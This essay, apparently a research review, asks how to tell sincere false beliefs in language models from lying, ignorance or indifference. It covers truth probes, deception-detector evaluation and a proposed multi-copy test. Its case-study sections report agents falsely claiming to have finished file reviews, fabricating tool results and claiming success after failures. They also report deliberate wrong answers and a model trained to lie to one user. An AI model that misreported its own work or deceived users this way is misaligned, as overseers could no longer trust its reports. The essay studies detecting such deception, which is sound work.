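In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simpler probes and found that the activations for true and false sentences often lay on opposite sides of a straight boundary. A probe trained on one subject could also work on a very different one. When they shifted the activations along the probe's direction, they could make a model treat a false sentence as true or a true one as false. This is closer to evidence of belief than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the model was using the information the probe detected.

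Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) by adding "not" to sentences. Probes that worked well on ordinary sentences did little better than guessing on the negated ones, and sometimes worse, whereas a person who understands a sentence doesn't need separate training to understand its negation. A probe might learn to detect that "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" belong together. It would then correctly classify "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, but would do the same for "Canberra is not the capital of Australia".

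Later work partly fixed this problem. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, found that true and false sentences differ along two directions, one of which reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on sentences without negation mixes the two directions, but one trained on sentences with and without it can separate them. The paper's probe was right about 94% of the time. But *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, found that probes trained to detect a model's own mistakes worked on other tasks only when those tasks required similar skills. A probe's reading on a subject can also change partway through a conversation, as Gemma's readings on chakras did.

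Even a probe that generalised perfectly would have trouble with sincere false beliefs, because researchers label its training data by what is true rather than by what the model believes. Yamin and colleagues point out that such labels bring in information from outside the model. The difference hardly matters for ordinary facts, because a capable model believes most of them. But if the training set includes a falsehood that the model sincerely believes, the probe is trained to output "false" for a claim the model represents as true. A flexible enough probe may learn to do this, which would make it better at detecting truth but worse at detecting what the model believes.

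Using only settled facts for training avoids this, but the probe's errors can still be mistaken for the model's false beliefs. Suppose a probe reads a model's beliefs correctly 95% of the time, and researchers apply it to 500 false statements, 10 of which the model sincerely believes. On average, the probe will classify 9.5 of those 10 as believed, along with 24.5 of the other 490. Only about 28% of the statements it classifies as believed will then be sincere false beliefs, and that share falls as such beliefs become rarer.

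### A probe that needs no labels

A method that didn't use the truth at all would be ideal for finding false beliefs. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question with "No". They then searched for a direction in the activations that gave the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with as small a penalty as possible:

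penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The penalty's first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

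However, a probe can get a low penalty by tracking any property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks, whether that property is truth, "most people would accept this" or "the user thinks this". If a user believes that Sydney is the capital, a probe for the user's opinion could give the "Yes" text 0.99 and the "No" text 0.01 with almost no penalty. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried the method and found probes that satisfied the consistency condition well but were poor at telling true sentences from false ones.

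In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary, some probe that reports the group instead of the answer has the lowest possible penalty. In experiments, when they added one of two random words to the end of each text, the method tended to find the word, and when they added the opinion of a character named Alice, it could find her opinion. The experiments on sycophancy all put someone's opinion in the prompt, which is where this method is most likely to mistake the user's belief for the model's.

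### Finding a case where the belief is known

To measure how well a detector of false beliefs works, you need test cases where you already know what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that such cases are scarce. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal, but it finds much the same difficulty with simpler cases, in which a model says something it knows is false.

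One of its examples shows how easily a response can be mislabeled as deception. A user asks a multiple-choice question about modifying viruses, says that the right answer will help them make a biological weapon, and allows only a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a letter it knew was wrong, then announced that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model was hardly trying to fool anyone, even though knowingly giving a wrong answer looks like a clear case of deception.

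A false statement may also be a habit with no belief behind it. The paper compares this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers have trained a language model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, and the same two explanations are possible there. Calling its answers "lies" assumes that the model has a belief that they contradict.

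Training a model on documents can implant a chosen claim with considerable belief depth, but checking that it worked requires the same measures researchers are trying to validate. The trained model may also differ from ordinary models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly, choosing questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a change of answer. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while models fine-tuned for safety experiments typically contradicted themselves often. A detector that worked on one of these fine-tuned models might be detecting its inconsistency, and could fail on a model that sincerely and consistently held a false belief.

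Questioning a model in several ways is usually enough to establish what it believes, unless it is lying consistently. Researchers then have to infer its belief from its answers in other conversations. This inference can fail because a prompt can change what a model believes from one conversation to the next, as seems to have happened when Gemini believed it was Qwen.

### What written reasoning can settle

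A model sometimes provides the missing label by writing in its reasoning that the answer it is about to give is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (late 2025) accepts such statements as sound evidence for models of that time.

The absence of a written admission is much weaker evidence of honesty than an admission is of lying. If researchers label every answer without an admission as honest, they will mislabel any lies the model didn't admit to. A detector trained on those labels may learn to recognise the wording of admissions, which human readers can already do, and miss the unadmitted lies it is needed to find.

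A model that sincerely holds a false belief won't admit in its reasoning that the belief is false. A model convinced that Sydney is Australia's capital would argue for Sydney, but so might a model that had already settled on that answer to please the user and was writing a justification. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could often detect, before a model had written any reasoning, that it would follow a hint. So we can't conclude that an argument produced the answer just because the argument looks sound.

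*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* held that models at the time still had to write out their plans to carry out a complicated deception, but expected this to change as models became able to do more reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If such a model gives a false answer to a hard question, there may be no written reasoning to check for signs that it knew the answer was false.

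## A test that could tell conviction from the alternatives

When a model makes a false claim and its written reasoning contains no admission, each available measure leaves at least two of the four explanations open. Using several measures together should narrow them down, provided the measures don't all fail for the same reason. The test proposed here combines them. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have put them together.

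### Four versions of one model

A model can have deceived itself about something only if it once had the truth available. The test therefore starts with a model that already answers questions but hasn't had approval training, and with claims that this model reliably gets right. Researchers would then train three copies of it:

- One copy gets approval training from raters who like a certain false claim and can't check it.
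- Another gets the same amount of training with a neutral reward, for example for keeping its answers to a certain length.
- The last learns the same false claim from synthetic documents, as in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues.

The neutral copy shows how much any further training changes the model. Pandey used sham training in a similar way when training two models to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Probes trained to detect sycophancy still recognised lying about as well as before, and vice versa. Their AUROC changed by less than 0.026 after the real training and by less than 0.002 after the sham training. Evidently, behaviour can change a lot while an internal signal barely changes.

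The copy trained on documents is a check on the tests. If they can't detect conviction in a model that researchers have deliberately misinformed, their failure to detect it in the approval-trained copy is weak evidence that it is absent. A model instructed to pretend would similarly show whether the tests can detect override.

As Yao and colleagues point out, the rate at which a model changes its answers depends on both how far a claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer. Researchers should therefore compare claims that the starting model and its copies hold about equally firmly. They should also check that the starting model makes the false claim at least occasionally, because in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, approval training can only amplify tendencies the model already has.

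Once a copy has made the false claim, researchers would duplicate the conversation and run one test in each duplicate, so that no answer could influence another. They would also run the tests in fresh conversations. A belief that training had put into the weights should appear in both, but one formed during the original conversation would appear only in the duplicates.

### What each explanation predicts

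| Test | Ignorance | Override | Indifference | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Guesses | Gives the truth | Gives whatever usually goes down well | Gives the falsehood |
| Audience that prefers the truth | Guesses, or admits not knowing | Gives the truth | Sounds more careful but is no more accurate | Gives the falsehood |
| Task that depends on the fact | Makes errors in no particular direction | Acts on the truth | Shows no consistent pattern | Acts on the falsehood |
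| Sustained challenge | Gives way easily | Admits the truth once honesty costs nothing | Agrees with the challenger, right or wrong | Gives way to evidence but not to insistence |
| Activations before and after approval training | No clear reading at either stage | Falsehood reads as false at both stages | Falsehood reads as false at both, with little effect on the answer | Falsehood reads as false before and true after |

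The audience in the second row must want an accurate answer without revealing its own opinion. Otherwise an indifferent model could please the audience by repeating that opinion.

The clearest evidence against conviction would be the model telling this audience the truth and acting on the truth when a task depended on it. It would also count against conviction if a probe found no change in the model's activations, as long as the same probe had detected the change in the copy trained on documents. If the neutral copy came to believe the falsehood as often as the approval-trained copy, approval wouldn't be the cause, even if the belief was real.

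Self-deception requires something like a motive as well as conviction. Researchers could look for a motive by training several copies of the model with different rewards for the false claim and checking whether the bias grows with the reward, as Kunda's results suggest it might.

Some results would fit no column of the table, such as a model that asserted the falsehood to every audience, including one that wanted the truth, but acted on the truth when doing tasks. Audi might call this self-deception, as might Funkhouser and Fernández, but the table is designed for Mele's kind, in which the person ends up believing the falsehood.

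A model could override what it knew in both its statements and its actions, while its network stored the truth in a form that probes couldn't read. No current test could distinguish this case from conviction.

### Weighing the results

None of these results would be conclusive, but we can estimate how much each should change our minds. To use invented numbers, suppose that before testing the approval-trained copy, we give ignorance a probability of 10%, since the starting model knew the answer. We give override and indifference 40% each and conviction 10%. The copy then acts on the falsehood in a task that depends on the fact. To update, we multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of that result if the explanation were true, then divide each product by the sum of all four.

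| Explanation | Before | Chance of this result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Override | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 13% |
| Indifference | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Conviction | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 30% |

The products add up to 0.30. Conviction is now three times as likely as before, but indifference is still more likely because it had a higher starting probability and would produce this result fairly often.

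Suppose a probe classifies the falsehood as true, which happens 90% of the time if the model is convinced and 30% of the time otherwise. This result triples the odds of conviction from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56%. If a second probe with the same rates gives the same result, and we treat the two as independent, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 79%.

But both probes may be tracking the answer that the conversation calls for, in which case they will usually make the same errors. Suppose that when the first probe reads "true", the second also reads "true" 95% of the time if the model is convinced and 80% of the time if it isn't. The second reading then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19, raising the probability of conviction from 56% to 60%.

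Kaiser and Enderby (2026) ran into a flaw of this kind in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They used three types of probe to test whether models believe what they say about their own sentience. When they told Qwen3-32B to answer "Yes" to everything, one probe's reading for claims that the model was sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. A second type was also strongly affected, but the simplest, a logistic regression, stayed below 0.25. Anyone who had used only the first two would have seen them agree and might have taken that as confirmation.

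The same problem affects the behavioural tests. Asking a neutral question and using an audience that prefers the truth both rely on what the model says, so a model that lied to everyone would appear convinced in both tests. Either test is better combined with a task that depends on the fact, because keeping up the lie would then hurt the model's performance.

### An agent that says it has finished

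A false report that a job is done is easy to check because a log records what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files. The files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

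By that generous standard, the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read at least part of every file.

Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusions about intent, and all four explanations could apply. The agent had a record of which files it had opened, but it may not have checked it. Some agents had also delegated part of the work to subagents and may have believed their reports. When the researchers required Claude models to delegate, the models read more of the files but were more often misleading about the remaining gaps. Their misleading statements could be sincere misinformation.

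Other experiments help to separate ignorance from override. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as a bank balance with a tool that never returned a usable answer. When the tool reported an error, the model never made up a value or a false excuse under the standard instructions. When the tool reported success but returned something unusable, it did so in up to 45.3% of cases, depending on the type of failure. A tendency to please the user could have led the model to invent a balance in either case, so much of the problem seems to be that it didn't recognise the failure.

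The researchers then added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, and the statements about retrieval were almost always right. The model could evidently recognise the failure when it had to check for one. This is evidence against a settled conviction that the retrieval had worked, but it doesn't show that the model had noticed the failure when it wasn't required to check.

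*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that false claims of success accompanied 45% of failures in simulated airline service and 47% in retail, compared with 3% in telecoms, where a simulated user could check the result independently. An agent that claims success despite knowing it failed should be more honest when someone can catch it. But a user who reports that the phone still doesn't work also gives the agent information, so an agent that was sincerely mistaken would make fewer false claims too. Advani notes that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

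Suppose researchers apply the full test to an agent that has opened 17 of 20 files and reports that it reviewed them all. They make three copies of the conversation at that point. They ask the first copy which files it opened, and tell the second that an auditor wants an accurate list and won't mind gaps. They give the third copy time to open three more files and see which it picks. An agent that knew about the gap would have good reason to pick the three it had skipped, while one that believed its report would have no particular reason to.

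The testers then challenge two duplicates of the agent by telling each that it never opened a particular file. One had skipped the file, and the other had read it. A deferential agent would accept the claim in both cases. A convinced agent would deny it in both cases until it saw the log, and an overriding agent would accept it only for the file it had skipped.

The agent can reread its transcript before answering these questions, so a correct answer may show what it has just worked out rather than what it took to be true when it wrote the report. Researchers could avoid this problem by applying a probe while the agent writes the report. They could calibrate the probe on statements about files the agent had or hadn't opened, using the log to label each statement.

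Researchers could also train one copy of a model with raters who see only the final report and another with raters who see the log. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to finish their work, but they didn't test this. They report that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders who rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it reduced the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

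### A model that says it has no experiences

The test is much less useful for claims that nobody can check, such as an assistant's statement that it has no consciousness or feelings. Developers often train models to make such statements. At best, the test can show whether a model makes them sincerely, but not whether they are true.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. In each of 4,595 conversations, the model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", responded to it, then described and rated what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0%. Models that denied having preferences went on to deny having experiences 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for the others. Denial rates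 ranged from near zero for Meta's Llama models to between 82% and 95% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family.

DeTure argues that these denials misrepresent the models' own states, because models that denied having preferences then chose prompts about subjects such as "the room you exist in when no one is prompting you". But a model that is asked for a prompt has to produce something, and its choice doesn't show that it enjoys the subject. The theme analysis, which relied on a language model, also covered only 100 prompts from conversations that began with a denial, so it can't show whether other models choose these themes any less. DeTure acknowledges that the study measures whether self-reports are coherent, not whether they're accurate, that it relies on AI judges, and that its correlations don't establish causes.

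The table's comparison of models before and after training is also hard to apply to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, because it had no clear belief about itself for later training to replace. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports that before this later training, the model spoke of itself as an AI in only 0.8% of its replies to plain questions about its inner life. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for its pretraining text, but about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that came next.

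The finished model's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. That looks more like indifference than conviction, though the instruction implies that the usual answer is not the plain one. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models in the study were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may be more consistent.

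Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, found that self-reports from much larger models could also change with how a tool was described. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and they rated their distress from 1 to 7 at each step. They could use a tool that was described as relieving "processing strain" but did nothing. After using it, they rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A neutral tool that checked the system's status lowered the ratings by 0 to 0.57 points.

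The models chose when to use the tools, so some of the drop might have happened anyway after a peak, but the neutral tool partly controls for that. The description alone produced the effect, even without the tool's reassuring reply. When told to ignore such language, Gemini and Grok still showed the effect, while Claude stopped using the tool.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The reports may have been false, or the description may have changed the models' internal state, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. A third possibility is that the models believed the description and inferred that their strain must have gone down. They would then have been sincere but misinformed by the researcher's false description. The ratings are the same in all three cases.

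Researchers have also looked for signs that models' usual denials of experience are insincere. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Between 66% and 100% of replies described an experience, depending on the model. Six of the models almost never described one after a history task, after a prompt about consciousness as a concept, or with no preparation. The automatic judge counted the seventh, Claude 4 Opus, as claiming experience in 100% of replies even without preparation. But the sample replies from that condition express only uncertainty, which casts some doubt on the judge.

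Berg and colleagues also adjusted internal features associated with deception and role play in Llama 3.3 70B. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they strengthened them. Suppression also produced more truthful answers than strengthening on TruthfulQA (0.44 against 0.20). They suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences, which would make the denials a case of override.

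That reading faces several objections. The gap on TruthfulQA could arise because strengthening the features makes the model less truthful, even if suppressing them doesn't make it more truthful. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing the features may give the model a new belief that it is conscious instead of revealing one it already had. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models might imitate how people describe their experiences without representing this as role play, in which case the features would not detect the imitation. Changing the activations can also make a model more inclined to say yes. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a different intervention led to "yes" answers to absurd questions at rates that peaked at 12% to 16%. Those rates are too low to explain the 96%, but they show why such experiments need questions with known answers.

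Šekrst makes a related objection to *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), which steered models along a direction that separates claims of consciousness from denials. Steering a model this way changes how likely it is to claim consciousness but provides little evidence about whether the claim is true. A probe for conviction built from the model's own assertions would have the same problem.

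Kaiser and Enderby come closest to running the table's test of activations, although they didn't compare models before and after approval training. To separate belief from output, they trained their probes partly on questions where the model was told to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth. For questions about whether Qwen3-32B was sentient, the logistic regression probe gave an average probability of 0.07 that the true answer was yes, compared with 0.98 for the same questions about humans. The probe classified some other trained denials as untruthful, such as the model's denials that it knew how certain frauds work, so it is less likely that the probe simply labels whatever a model has learned to say as true.

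They also tried a prompt similar to the one used by Berg and colleagues. Qwen's average probability of saying yes rose to 0.31, but the probe's reading stayed at 0.05. If the probe tracks belief, Qwen was insincere when it claimed experience, not when it denied it. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, but in GPT-OSS-20B the probe's reading rose as well.

Evidence of this kind could count against override, but it can't show whether a sincere denial of experience is false, because no current test can tell whether a model has experiences. Even if the denial were false, we couldn't call it self-deception unless the model had once had evidence of its experiences. That evidence would have to come from some ability to observe itself, since its training text describes human experience and its raters can't see its internal states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that models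 can sometimes detect when researchers have planted a concept in their activations, but a model could do that without having any experiences.
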